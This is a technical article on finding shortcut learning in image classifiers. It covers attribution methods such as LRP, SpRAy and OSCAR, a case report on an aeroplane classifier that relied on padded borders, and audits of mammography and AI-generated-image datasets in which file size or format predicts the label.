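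In the example, the three products are 2, 2 and −1. The rule ignores the −1, so the first two inputs each supply half of the positive total of 4. The output of 3 splits into relevances of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. If the first input is a neuron with positive contributions of 3 and 1 from the layer below, its 1.5 splits again into 1.125 and 0.375. The relevance of a pixel that feeds several neurons is the sum of the shares it receives from them.

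No relevance is gained or lost between layers, so each layer's total equals the original score. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) compare this conservation to the law that the current flowing into a junction must flow out again. Conservation lets a developer add up the relevance of a region, such as the padded bars, to get the region's share of the score. Removing the region can change the score by a different amount. The first input has a relevance of 1.5, but removing it lowers the output by 2.

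LRP is really a family of rules, and the same neuron gets quite different scores from them:

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Occlusion with zero | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| LRP, all contributions | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| LRP, all contributions, ε = 0.1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | −0.97 | 2.90 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
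| LRP, α = 2 and β = −1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| LRP, squared weights | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |

Counting all contributions is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that this holds for whole networks of a common type. Because this rule divides by the sum of the contributions, it can assign very large relevance when that sum is close to zero. If the contributions are 2, 2 and −3.9, the sum is 0.1, and the first input receives 20 times the neuron's own relevance. Adding a small constant ε to the sum reduces this effect, but relevance is then no longer exactly conserved. With ε = 0.1, the multiple falls to 10.

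The αβ rule scales positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, and the positive-only rule is the case α = 1, β = 0. Lapuschkin and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1 for their photograph classifier, while *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) used the positive-only rule on brain scans. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), the main problem with these variants is that such settings need to be adjusted for each dataset.

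Any rule that multiplies inputs by weights gives no relevance to an input of zero. Lapuschkin and colleagues met this problem in the video games, whose black backgrounds have the value zero, and switched to the squared-weight rule in the lowest layer. A map made with the positive-only rule throughout would also leave blank any zero padding added after normalisation, even if the network relied on it. Black bars added before normalisation can receive relevance because normalisation changes their value from zero.

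Conservation doesn't guarantee that relevance is assigned to the right inputs. Another rule splits a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, even those with a weight of zero, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns more generally that some LRP rules can give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) reviews work reporting that, under some conditions, maps from such methods become unrelated to the task. Their reliability therefore needs to be tested on models with known defects.

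### Why a handful of maps is not enough

Even a perfect map explains only one prediction. Delzer and Bender point out that a model relying on a shortcut can still produce many sensible-looking maps, because many images don't contain the shortcut.

Suppose a network relies on padded borders to classify 3% of the photographs in a class. A developer who examines 20 randomly chosen maps from that class has a 54% chance of seeing none that show the problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer must examine 99 maps per class, or nearly 2,000 for a benchmark with 20 classes and 99,000 for one with 1,000. The developer must also recognise that the map is unusual. Anders and colleagues stress that such a search depends on the examiner's perception and knowledge of the subject, and people tend to look at the object they expect to matter.

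Averaging the maps of a class saves work, but it reveals common strategies better than rare ones. The Fisher vector classifier that relied on watermarks to recognise horses also recognised boats mainly by the water below them, so its average map for boats is brightest at the bottom. A strategy that affects 3% of the images would add only 3% of its usual brightness to an average map.

### Grouping the maps

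Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in their study of the horse photographs, sorts maps by similarity so that an analyst can inspect a few groups. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Each map is now a list of 400 numbers.
3. Link each map to its k nearest neighbours, the maps whose lists differ least from its own. The researchers set k to the logarithm of the number of maps, which is about 5 for 200 maps.
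4. Record the links in a table W, with a 1 where either map is among the other's nearest neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. Put each map's number of links on the diagonal of a second table, D, and compute the graph Laplacian, L = D − W.
5. Find the eigenvalues of L and count those at or near zero. This gives the number of groups.
6. Assign each map to a group and look at the maps and photographs in each one.

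The fifth step works because L has one eigenvalue of zero for each separate group of linked maps. L acts on a list of numbers, one per map, and replaces each number with the sum of its differences from the numbers of the linked maps. An eigenvalue λ belongs to a list that L multiplies by λ, so an eigenvalue of zero belongs to a list that L turns into zeros. This happens only if linked maps have equal numbers. If all the maps are connected, directly or through other maps, they must all have the same number, which gives one eigenvalue of zero. If they form two connected groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, which allows two independent lists and gives two eigenvalues of zero.

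In a small example with six maps, four have their relevance centred on the object and two have it on the border. Each map is linked to every other map in its group and to none in the other group. For the four object maps, the graph Laplacian L has 3 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. Multiplying L by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives all zeros, since 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, and multiplying it by (1, −1, 0, 0) gives (4, −4, 0, 0), four times the original. The eigenvalues for this group are 0, 4, 4 and 4, and those for the border pair are 0 and 2. The full set is therefore 0, 0, 2, 4, 4, 4, with one zero for each of the two strategies.

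Real groups are seldom so separate. Adding a single link between a border map and an object map changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.49, 2.43, 4, 4 and 5.09. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second still points to two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues show how this signal fades as clusters spread out, using artificial data drawn from four bell-shaped clusters with centres 2 units apart. At a standard deviation of 0.2, the first four eigenvalues are zero. At 0.4 they are small but not zero, with a clear jump after the fourth, and at 0.8 the jump is gone. For real maps, they used a version of L that adjusts for the number of links, to compare classes of different sizes.

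On the horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's maps formed four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, another on the hurdles at riding competitions, and two on the watermark, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape. The photographs themselves formed a single group, so clustering them would not have exposed the watermark. The neural network's maps also formed a single group. The researchers already knew about the watermark from reading individual maps, so finding it again mainly served to check the method. Clustering the maps also revealed the padded borders on the aeroplane photographs, which the same researchers had missed when reading maps by eye.

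### What the analyst still has to decide

Eigenvalues don't distinguish shortcuts from legitimate strategies, so a person has to look at the hurdles and decide that a horse classifier shouldn't depend on them. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) recommends that model developers and subject experts do this together, since a doctor may recognise a mark on a medical image that looks meaningless to a programmer.

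Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to automate part of the search in datasets with too many classes to examine one by one. Their method divides each class's maps into clusters in several ways, compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them, and averages the results into one score per class. An analyst can then start with the classes whose maps separate most cleanly. A high score only marks a class as worth examining, because the maps of two valid strategies can also separate cleanly.

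A low score does not rule out an artifact either. If a network relies on the border in every image of a class, the maps are all alike and form one group, just as they would if the network always relied on the object. The average map would show the reliance on the border, so it makes sense to inspect that map even when there is only one group.

The number of neighbours, k, limits how rare a strategy SpRAy can isolate. In the toy case, setting k to 3 forces each border map to link to two object maps, because there is only one other border map. If those links spread evenly over the four object maps, the eigenvalues become 0, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 6, and the border strategy no longer shows up as a group. Setting k to 1 can instead split the four object maps into two pairs, which gives three zero eigenvalues and one strategy too many. In general, a fully separate group needs at least k + 1 maps. With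 200 maps and k = 5, that is six maps, or 3% of the class.

Shrinking the maps also affects the result. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained similar groups with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50, which suggests that grid size matters little for watermarks and borders. But a grid compares relevance at fixed positions, which is probably why one watermark produced two groups. A cue that appeared in a different place in each picture might not produce a group at all.

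Attribution maps for brain scans can be compared by position in the image or by position in the brain. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) downsamples the maps to 2 mm voxels and then averages them within each group. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* also warps the maps to fit a standard brain, while keeping the unwarped versions. Keeping both is sensible because warping aligns the anatomy but can scatter an artifact that always appears at the same place in the image.

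Many preprocessing artifacts have no specific location in the image. Pahde and colleagues distinguish objects that a map can outline, such as rulers and plasters, from slight shifts in colour or brightness. The texture left by resizing and the offsets left by normalisation are like the colour shifts because they cover the whole image, including the object. If a map highlights a horse, the model may be responding to the horse's shape or to the smoothness of its pixels.

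When cues overlap, Delzer and Bender recommend clustering the relevance of neurons deeper in the network, where different neurons may respond to shape and to texture. People can't read relevance in deep layers as a picture, so the analyst has to infer what a cluster has in common from the images in it.

Delzer and Bender also tested SpRAy on known cues. They trained networks on nine dataset versions in which a cue, such as the opacity of a watermark, mostly agreed with the label, then tried to identify from the maps which images had the cue. They experimented with different layers, numbers of eigenvectors, ways of shrinking the maps and clustering algorithms, but got no usable result on four of the nine versions. Two of those failures came from a hair-colour task in which the cue was the person's gender, which involves many facial features at once.

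They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue would have found the settings that worked. Their test was harder than noticing a shortcut because it required a correct label for each image, and in most versions the groups that broke the pattern had only eight training images each. Even so, their result suggests that a SpRAy analysis that finds no shortcut is weak evidence that none exists.

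### Testing a suspected cue with three models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025) describes OSCAR, a method that statistically tests one suspected cue instead of searching for groups. It requires three models. The test model is the one under suspicion. The attribute model learns to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, from the same kind of image. The baseline model learns the original task from data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated.

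The procedure computes attribution maps for all three models on the same test images and divides every map into the same regions. Within each image, it ranks the regions from most to least important. It then takes each region's median rank over all images, which gives one ranking per model. Because the procedure compares ranks, the three models' maps don't need to be on the same scale.

If the test model uses the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's. But any two models trained on portraits may favour the face over the background, so some resemblance is to be expected anyway. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the baseline's ranking can explain and correlates what is left:

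ρ = (r_TA − r_TB r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

Here r_TA is the ordinary correlation between the test and attribute models' rankings, and B stands for the baseline. If r_TA is 0.6, r_TB is 0.7 and r_AB is 0.5, the partial correlation ρ is 0.40, so about a third of the apparent agreement came from what both models share with the baseline.

Achara and colleagues tried this on hair colour in celebrity photographs, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The suspected attribute was sex or gender in all three. For the photographs and X-rays, they made this attribute agree with the label in all but 50 of 10,000 training images. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for the photographs, 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays, and 0.89 for the brain scans.

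More tellingly, the correlation fell as the shortcut was weakened. When 40% of the training images went against the pattern, the correlation was negative for the photographs and close to zero for the X-rays. The ordinary correlation between the test and attribute models changed less, which supports using a baseline.

The researchers also tested how well a simple classifier could predict gender from the networks' features. It reached an AUC of 0.982 for a ResNet-50 trained on the unbalanced hair data and 0.972 for the model trained on balanced data. The two networks therefore contained almost the same information about gender, but the first did much worse on its weakest combination of hair colour and gender.

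OSCAR's evidence is correlational. Two models can rely on the same region for different reasons, and Achara and colleagues don't assume that the baseline is free of shortcuts. Their significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent. Most of the maps came from Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the features of a late layer. In a ResNet-50, that layer has only 7 by 7 positions for a 224-pixel image, so neighbouring regions share much of their information and the test produces small p-values too often. Each position also covers a square 32 pixels wide, which is too coarse to isolate a narrow border.

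In an experiment closer to an intervention, the researchers weakened the features from regions that OSCAR had linked to the attribute and strengthened those from regions linked to the task, without retraining the network. On the hair task, the ResNet-50's accuracy on its weakest group rose from 21% to 75%. Making the same adjustments in the wrong places left it at 21% on average, so the gain depended on location. A second network improved from 17% to 38%. On the X-rays, however, one network gained about four percentage points and the other lost one, perhaps because the fluid and the signs of sex overlap in the chest. The researchers also had to tune the strength of the adjustment on images with known attributes.

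These experiments did not involve preprocessing artifacts, but the method could suit some of them. Someone has to name the attribute first, so a developer who had never thought of padding as a cue would have had no reason to test the aeroplane classifier for it. Every image must then be labelled with the attribute, which takes a lot of work for a plaster on the skin but almost none for an image's original width or file format, which the stored file records. The images must also be roughly aligned, and there must be enough exceptions to the link between attribute and class to train a baseline. If every malignant scan came from a large file and every benign one from a small file, no balanced training set would exist.

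## A case report: the aeroplane classifier that used its padded borders

In 2015, a group of researchers examined attribution maps from an image classifier they had trained and concluded that it recognised objects by the objects themselves. In 2019, the same researchers and one new colleague reported that the classifier, which they had not retrained, recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding that their own pipeline had added. They found this by comparing its maps across whole classes.

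### A model with good scores

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) set out to measure how much two classifiers rely on context, meaning everything in a picture other than the object. The two were the Fisher vector classifier that recognised horses by a watermark and the neural network with the padding defect. (Bach has since published under the name Lapuschkin.)

The researchers started from a reference network that came with Caffe, a neural network library. It was already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection than PASCAL VOC. They gave it 20 new outputs, one for each PASCAL VOC class, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 11,530 photographs from the benchmark's 2012 edition. The network scores each class separately because one photograph can show both a horse and a person.

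The pipeline shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longest side and made it square by repeating the pixels at its edge. It then cut out five squares 227 pixels wide, one at each corner and one in the centre, and added a mirror image of each. This produced 115,300 training pictures, each used about 33 times in training.

For a 4:3 landscape photograph, the central square includes part of the padding at the top and bottom, and each corner square includes its full height at either the top or the bottom. Every fine-tuning input made from a photograph of this common shape therefore contained some padding.

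On the 2007 test set, the network reached an average precision of 88.08% for aeroplanes. Only the person class scored higher, at 92.43%, and the mean over all 20 classes was 72.12%. The test photographs had been padded in the same way, so a network that used the padding could do well on them.

The measure of context did not reveal the problem either. Bach and colleagues divided the average relevance per pixel outside the box around an object by the average inside it, so a low ratio means the network relies mostly on the object. Aeroplanes were among the classes with the lowest ratios. But an average ratio, like an average map, can hide a strategy that the network uses on only a few images. If the ratio were 2 for one in twenty aeroplane photographs and 0.2 for the rest, the average would be only 0.29.

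Bach and colleagues concluded that the neural network ignores context, and recommended using attribution maps to choose between models. A developer who followed this advice would have chosen the neural network over the Fisher vector classifier. That would probably have been the better choice, but the maps did not show that the network was free of shortcuts.

The group also released the network through Caffe's Model Zoo, a public list of trained models. The network's entry there has a warning against adding a softmax layer, which would make each class's score depend on the other classes' scores, but no mention of padding.

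### The clue in the eigenvalues

In their 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to each class and compared the five smallest eigenvalues. For most classes, the second eigenvalue was much larger than the first and the rest followed at roughly even intervals, so there was no sign of separate groups of maps.

The researchers looked more closely at the network's aeroplane maps because several of the smallest eigenvalues had unusually large gaps between them. The second eigenvalue alone would not have singled out this class, since two other classes had lower ones.

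They plotted the aeroplane photographs and their maps with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a flat chart. In the plot of the photographs alone, aeroplanes flying in clear blue sky formed a group separate from those on runways or in front of airport buildings. Clustering the maps picked out only some of the sky photographs. In one small cluster, the relevance lay in the rows that the pipeline had added along the top and bottom borders.

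The group had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. One likely reason is that the padding on these photographs looks like more sky. A viewer who sees relevance at the top of such a picture may assume the network is responding to the original photograph's background.

### What the padding revealed

The useful information was in what the bars looked like. Repeating a row of clear sky produces a smooth blue band, whereas repeating a row of treetops or roofs produces vertical streaks. The presence of bars alone could not have helped the network much. Of the roughly 4,700 padded test photographs without an aeroplane, about 3,800 were in landscape format and so had bars at the top and bottom too.

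The correlation therefore began in the photographs, because people often photograph aeroplanes against the sky. The pipeline made the correlation easier to detect by turning a single row of edge pixels into a band that did not vary from top to bottom. This fits the definition of a preprocessing artifact, but the sky would still have been in the photographs without the padding. The Fisher vector classifier received unpadded photographs in their original proportions and still relied on plain background in the upper half of the picture to recognise aeroplanes.

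Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the padding on aeroplane photographs as mostly uniform and blue. They don't report how often photographs of birds or boats, which also tend to include sky, have similar padding. The strength of the correlation between smooth borders and the aeroplane label is therefore unknown.

### Six ways to make a photograph square

To test whether the network used the padding, the researchers kept its weights fixed and changed how the pipeline made test photographs square. They measured how much each of five alternatives changed the average aeroplane score compared with the original method. All five lowered the average score for photographs that showed aeroplanes.

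| How the photograph becomes square | Change in aeroplane score | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the edge pixels | Baseline | Nothing; training used this method |
| Add sky-blue bars | Smaller drop than with cropping | A hard edge appears where the bar meets the photograph |
| Crop to the central square | Drop | The sides disappear and the centre becomes larger |
| Mirror the edge of the photograph | Drop | Clouds or parts of the aeroplane may appear twice |
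| Add bars in one random colour | Much larger drop than with sky blue | A hard edge and an unusual colour appear |
| Add random noise | Largest drop | A texture appears that ordinary photographs lack |

In two examples, sky-blue bars raised the score slightly above the baseline, even though the blue did not match the sky. They also strengthened the relevance at the border, or created it where there had been little.

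The researchers then repeated the test on all photographs without an aeroplane. Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the aeroplane score further, while bars in a suitable plain colour raised it. The network treated the plain bars as evidence for an aeroplane and parts of the real objects as evidence against one.

This second test matters because it adds the suspected cue to pictures of things other than aeroplanes. The network had no softmax layer, so the aeroplane score could not have risen just because the scores for other classes fell. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the network used the appearance of the border.

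### Top and bottom, left and right

Lapuschkin and colleagues also split the photographs without an aeroplane by orientation. About 3,800 landscape photographs needed padding at the top and bottom, and about 900 portrait photographs needed it at the sides. On average, plain bars raised the aeroplane score more at the top and bottom than at the sides.

The researchers attribute this to how people photograph aeroplanes. Pointing the camera upwards tends to leave out the ground and anything on it, so the top and bottom edges show plain sky. This explanation fits the attribution maps, in which the side borders received only weak relevance.

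A simpler explanation, compatible with theirs, is also possible. Aeroplanes are wide, so photographs of them are probably mostly in landscape format. Few of the aeroplane images used in training would then have had bars at the sides, so the network would have had little opportunity to learn to associate such bars with the class.

The comparison also uses different photographs for portrait and landscape, and any difference in their subjects could affect how the network responds to a plain bar. A cleaner test would be to crop a landscape and a portrait version from the same photograph and pad both.

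### How much of the drop came from unfamiliar padding?

Noise produced the largest drop, but that result is also the hardest to interpret. The network had been fine-tuned on images padded with repeated edge pixels, and nothing in those images resembles a frame of random dots. The score could have fallen because the noise removed a cue for aeroplanes, disrupted the network's processing in general, or did both.

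Noise sharply lowered the score and removed the relevance at the border, but the relevance in the centre of the map looked almost the same. This favours the first explanation, because the centre would probably have changed too if noise had disrupted everything. However, a map mainly shows how relevance is distributed. If the researchers scaled each map to its own maximum, as they did for their video-game experiments, two centres could look alike but contribute different amounts to the score.

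Sky-blue bars lowered the aeroplane score much less than randomly coloured bars, although both have the same shape and are new to the network, so colour must matter. Randomly coloured bars lowered it less than noise, which suggests that smoothness matters too. General unfamiliarity doesn't easily explain this order, though noise is arguably less familiar to the network than any plain colour.

With both kinds of plain bar, the network responded strongly to the hard line where one uniform area met another. Some of the effect of the sky-blue bars may come from this line rather than from the smooth area. Repeated edge pixels don't create such a line, so this response may have played little part in the original predictions.

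Cropping and mirroring avoid artificial colours but have their own side effects. Cropping a 4:3 photograph to a square removes a quarter of its width, which could easily include the nose or tail of an aeroplane. The drop after cropping is therefore weak evidence on its own.

The published tests track only the aeroplane score. Comparing it with the other 19 class scores would have helped show what the network associated with the sky-blue bars. If the bars raised only the aeroplane score, the network would very likely have linked them to aeroplanes specifically. If they also raised the bird score, the cue would be closer to "something in the sky".

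### A real defect of uncertain size

In the main text, Lapuschkin and colleagues call the defect Clever Hans behaviour and describe the effect of changing the padding as strong. In the supplementary analysis, however, they write that the model "does not dominantly depend" on the border to recognise aeroplanes correctly.

The two descriptions can both be true. The more cautious one is based on the low average ratio of context to object, which suggests that the aeroplane provides most of the evidence in a typical photograph. The border could still matter a great deal in the small cluster where it received the most relevance, and a class average can't show how much those predictions depend on it.

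The score changes also don't show how many errors the padding caused. If mirroring lowers every photograph's aeroplane score by the same amount, the ranking and the average precision stay the same. Sky-blue bars could reduce average precision more, because they lowered the score for aeroplane photographs and raised it for others, which brings the two groups closer together. Measuring average precision again with each kind of padding would have answered the question directly.

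The researchers warn that the model might produce many false alarms if used with a camera pointed at the sky. This prediction is plausible, since empty sky would provide smooth borders without an aeroplane. However, they ran the padding tests on benchmark photographs and reported average changes in score, not rates of false alarms.

It is also unclear when the network learned the cue. The main text places the problem in the final fine-tuning stage, for which the group had chosen the padding. But the researchers also asked whether padding during the earlier ImageNet training had contributed, because the network responded strongly to lines between uniform areas. Running the same tests on the network before fine-tuning could have helped to separate the effects of the two stages.

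The case shows that a network can use an artifact of routine preprocessing as a cue, and that experienced researchers can miss this while inspecting the network's maps. It can't show how often this happens, because the evidence concerns one fine-tuned network and one of its 20 classes. A network from another training run might have relied on the border more or less. The aeroplane class is also unusually prone to the problem, because few other subjects appear so often against a plain background that reaches the edges of the picture.

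### The next development cycle

Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed fixing the defect in the next version of the model by changing the training data and preprocessing. They did not recommend a particular kind of padding, and their experiments could not identify the best one because they changed the padding only for a network already trained on repeated edge pixels. A network trained with mirrored edges from the start might do just as well on aeroplanes, or it might learn a different cue from the mirrored rows.

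It is unclear whether anyone has retrained this classifier with different padding. In the group's follow-up work, Anders and colleagues searched for similar defects in other data, including ImageNet.

*Finding the Reflection Point* (2025), a later study of another model, suggests that mirroring has its own risks. The researchers used a public image dataset in which some pictures already had mirrored padding. They wrote an algorithm that looks for the line where a picture begins to repeat in reverse, then cuts off everything beyond it. They tested the result by using OWLv2, a released model that finds objects from a written description, to detect people and hard hats.

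Average precision rose when the researchers removed the padding, without any retraining. They attribute this to distorted copies of people in the mirrored areas, which the model had misinterpreted. The padding caused errors here by adding misleading content, and nothing in the test suggests that OWLv2 had learned to use padding as a shortcut. For the aeroplane classifier, mirrored padding would replace the smooth band at the edge with real image content, but that content could include a second, upside-down piece of an aeroplane.

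## Audits of datasets: predicting the label from image size, texture and file format

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the aeroplane classifier's defect years after training it, and they never reported how strongly smooth borders correlated with the aeroplane label. A dataset audit measures such correlations directly, and developers can run one before they train their main model.

### Models that ought to fail

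The auditor trains a control classifier, a simple model given only information that shouldn't predict the label, such as image width. If a hospital exports its scans the same way whether or not they show cancer, width is unrelated to the diagnosis, and the control's AUC on new patients should be about 0.50. A much higher AUC suggests that the files in the two classes differ in a way unrelated to disease.

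Predicting the label from these properties shows that they correlate with the label in the dataset, but not that a particular model uses them. A network that receives every image at 224 by 224 pixels doesn't receive the original widths, so a control that uses only widths can't show whether resizing leaves a trace of them in the network's input. To test that, the auditor needs a second control that uses only texture features computed from the resized images. Even if this control predicts the label, a given network may rely on something else, and finding out requires an intervention test.

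A low AUC is weaker evidence than a high one, because it shows only that the control, a simple model, could not predict the label well from the information it received.

### Six mammography datasets

Toufah and colleagues applied this design to six public mammography datasets in *Label leakage through file headers*. They were preparing to compare quantum and classical models on breast images when a control exposed a problem in one dataset. They expect that without the control, every model would have reached an AUC near 1.0, a reproducible but meaningless result.

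All of their controls use the same classifier, an ensemble of decision trees with default settings. The researchers left it untuned so that nobody could object that they had optimised it to raise an alarm. The controls differ only in what they receive:

- Geometry: width, height, aspect ratio and number of megapixels, which the file header gives without any decoding of pixels.
- Texture: two measures of sharpness and two of contrast, computed over the whole image after resizing.
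- Sub-collection: the prefix of the patient identifier, which shows which part of the dataset a patient belongs to.
- Record number: the serial number in the patient identifier.
- Age: the patient's age, for context only, because a link between age and cancer can be a fact about the patients and not a fault in the dataset.

If any control other than age exceeds an AUC of 0.60, training stops until someone has investigated the dataset. The threshold is a rule of thumb, not a statistical test, but in most of these datasets 0.60 is well above chance. Across 20 different splits of the patients into training and test groups, controls with AUCs near 0.50 had a standard deviation of at most 0.022.

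The rule is less reliable on a very small test set. With 37 images split almost evenly between the classes, the AUC of a control with no predictive power has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so it would exceed 0.60 about 15% of the time.

| Dataset | What the control received | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, local copy | Geometry | 1.000 |
| KAU-BCMD, local copy | Texture after resizing | 0.863 |
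| KAU-BCMD, public archive | Geometry | 0.979 |
| KAU-BCMD, public archive | Texture after resizing | 0.847 |
| CMMD | Geometry | 0.500 |
| CMMD | Texture | 0.628 |
| CMMD | Sub-collection | 0.775 |
| CMMD, first sub-collection only | Texture | 0.581 |
| CMMD, first sub-collection only | Record number | 0.993 |
| CBIS-DDSM | Geometry | 0.654 |
| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of the images | Geometry | 0.573 |
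| INbreast | Geometry | 0.486 |
| M-SYNTH (simulated images) | Texture and similar statistics | 0.507 |

### A diagnosis in the file header

The audit of KAU-BCMD, a dataset from King Abdulaziz University, compared images that radiologists had rated negative with images they had rated suspicious. In the local copy, 1,552 of the 1,865 negative images measured 2816 by 3584 pixels, while 98 of the 126 suspicious ones measured 467 by 578. No size occurred in both classes, so the image size in the file header was enough to determine the label.

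Both classes show whole breasts, so the small files were not close-ups of lesions. Different export or cropping procedures for the two classes would explain the pattern, but the researchers don't know how the files were produced.

They then checked a public archive from the data-sharing site Kaggle. Most of the suspicious images in the archive were exactly 800 pixels wider than in the local copy, but again no size occurred in both classes, so looking up each image's exact size would have separated them perfectly. The classifier's AUC was 0.979 rather than 1.0 only because of one patient, whose four images had a width that no other image shared. When this patient was in the test group, the training data contained no images of that width, and the classifier ranked the four images with negatives that were two pixels wider.

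Texture still predicted the class after resizing to 224 by 224 pixels, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.85 in the two copies, because a common final size doesn't give images a common history. Two other remedies also failed:

- Bringing every image to the same short side before the final resizing gave AUCs of 0.93 and 0.85.
- Keeping only images below 0.5 megapixels gave 1.00 and 0.98 for geometry and texture together. In the local copy, the remaining negatives still had about 0.48 megapixels and the suspicious images about 0.27.

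The texture results are harder to interpret than the geometry results because sharpness and contrast depend on the tissue in the picture as well as on how the file was exported. Some of the 0.85 in KAU-BCMD may therefore reflect anatomy. In CMMD's first sub-collection, where every image has the same dimensions, the same kind of control reached only 0.58. The researchers attribute this result to breast density but did not test that explanation. The gap suggests that most of the signal in KAU-BCMD came from processing, although the two datasets also differ in their patients and in how doctors assigned the labels.

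### Passing one control and failing the next

The fault in the Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD) is a difference in malignancy rates between its two sub-collections. In the first, 50.9% of the breasts had a malignant finding, compared with 98.4% in the second. All 5,202 images have identical dimensions, so the geometry control could do no better than chance. The texture control scored slightly above the threshold, which led the researchers to examine the sub-collections.

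Anyone who knows only the sub-collection can therefore predict the diagnosis fairly well. The second sub-collection holds 57.2% of all malignant breasts but only 2.2% of the benign ones. If a control scores everything in it above everything in the first, and ties count as half, the AUC is

0.5 + (0.572 − 0.022)/2 = 0.775

The dataset's makers openly described its two parts, so the risk comes from pooling them. Even without receiving the identifier, a network can learn any visible difference between the parts.

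The researchers then kept only the first sub-collection, which passed the geometry and texture controls. Its texture score of 0.581 was just under the cutoff of 0.60. The test set had 331 breasts, so the standard error was about 0.03, and another sample could easily have given a score above the cutoff.

They worked with this dataset until they tried the record number, which predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.993. The records run in long blocks of one diagnosis. Three consecutive tenths of the list contain no malignant cases, and the last two tenths are almost entirely malignant.

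A network given only pixels has no access to the record number either. It could exploit the order of the records only if something in the images, such as the scanner used, changed along the list. The researchers did not test for this. The result mainly shows that passing a control is weak evidence that a dataset has no artifacts, because a control detects only the problem its designer thought of.

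CBIS-DDSM, a collection of digitised X-ray films, is a borderline case. Predicting the label from geometry gave an average AUC of 0.654 over 20 splits of the patients, although 122 image sizes occurred in both classes. The researchers chose this average as their criterion for judging datasets after seeing the results. On the dataset's official test sets, the AUC was 0.588 for images of masses and 0.563 for images of calcifications, both below the threshold, but the researchers had only 37 of the calcification test images. Geometry may be relevant to the label here, because a larger breast gives a larger image where films have been cropped to the breast.

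### How far to trust the mammography audit

All three researchers work for Qanary, a company that develops mammography screening software, and two of them have a pending patent application on checking input data. They set the threshold in writing before running the CMMD controls but kept the protocol internal rather than registering it publicly. They ran the first KAU-BCMD controls before any protocol existed and added the sub-collection and record-number controls in response to earlier results. The original scripts for the first KAU-BCMD and CMMD values are no longer available.

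These weaknesses matter most for scores near 0.60. Three datasets passed, but two of them were tested only with the geometry control, and VinDr-Mammo would have failed at a threshold of 0.55. The KAU-BCMD result doesn't depend on the threshold, and anyone with the archive can check it by listing the image sizes.

Toufah and colleagues found correlations but did not train a diagnostic network with and without the leaking information, so it is unknown how much these differences would inflate a real model's score.

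### Real photographs as JPEGs, generated images without loss

Detectors of AI-generated images are especially prone to this problem. A good generated image looks real, so a detector has to look for faint traces, which a classifier that recognises cows does not need. The detector can easily learn irrelevant traces, such as those left by compression.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, compared six datasets used to train detectors of generated images. In all six, the generated images were PNGs, a lossless format. The real photographs were JPEGs in five of the datasets, and in the sixth most had been converted from JPEG to PNG. A control classifier given only the file type would have had an AUC of 1.0 on those five. Image sizes usually differed too, because each generator produces squares of a fixed size and photographs come in many shapes.

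Grommelt and colleagues then tested whether detectors use these differences. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on GenImage, a benchmark that combines photographs from ImageNet with the output of eight generators. When they compressed the generated test images as JPEGs, the detectors labelled many more of them as real. This could have happened because compression destroyed traces of generation, so they also compressed real photographs, which have no such traces.

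The test used portraits that the dataset's makers had stored as PNGs. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney recognised 80.5% of the uncompressed portraits as real. After JPEG compression at quality 95, where people rarely notice any loss, it recognised 94.8%, and at quality 60 it recognised all of them. This is strong evidence that the detector used compression as a sign of authenticity. It was not the only sign, because the detector also recognised most of the uncompressed portraits as real.

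The evidence on size is weaker. Detectors tended to make more mistakes on real photographs about the same size as the generated images they had trained on. For example, a detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel squares did well on all but very small photographs. But the team compared different photographs at each size instead of resizing the same ones, and small photographs may differ from large ones in other ways. Detectors trained on 512-pixel images also showed no clear trend with photograph size.

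Finally, the team retrained detectors on data without the two differences. They chose photographs with sides of 450 to 550 pixels and JPEG quality 96, then compressed 512-pixel generated images to the same quality. A ResNet-50's average accuracy across the benchmark's generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Most of these generators were absent from training.

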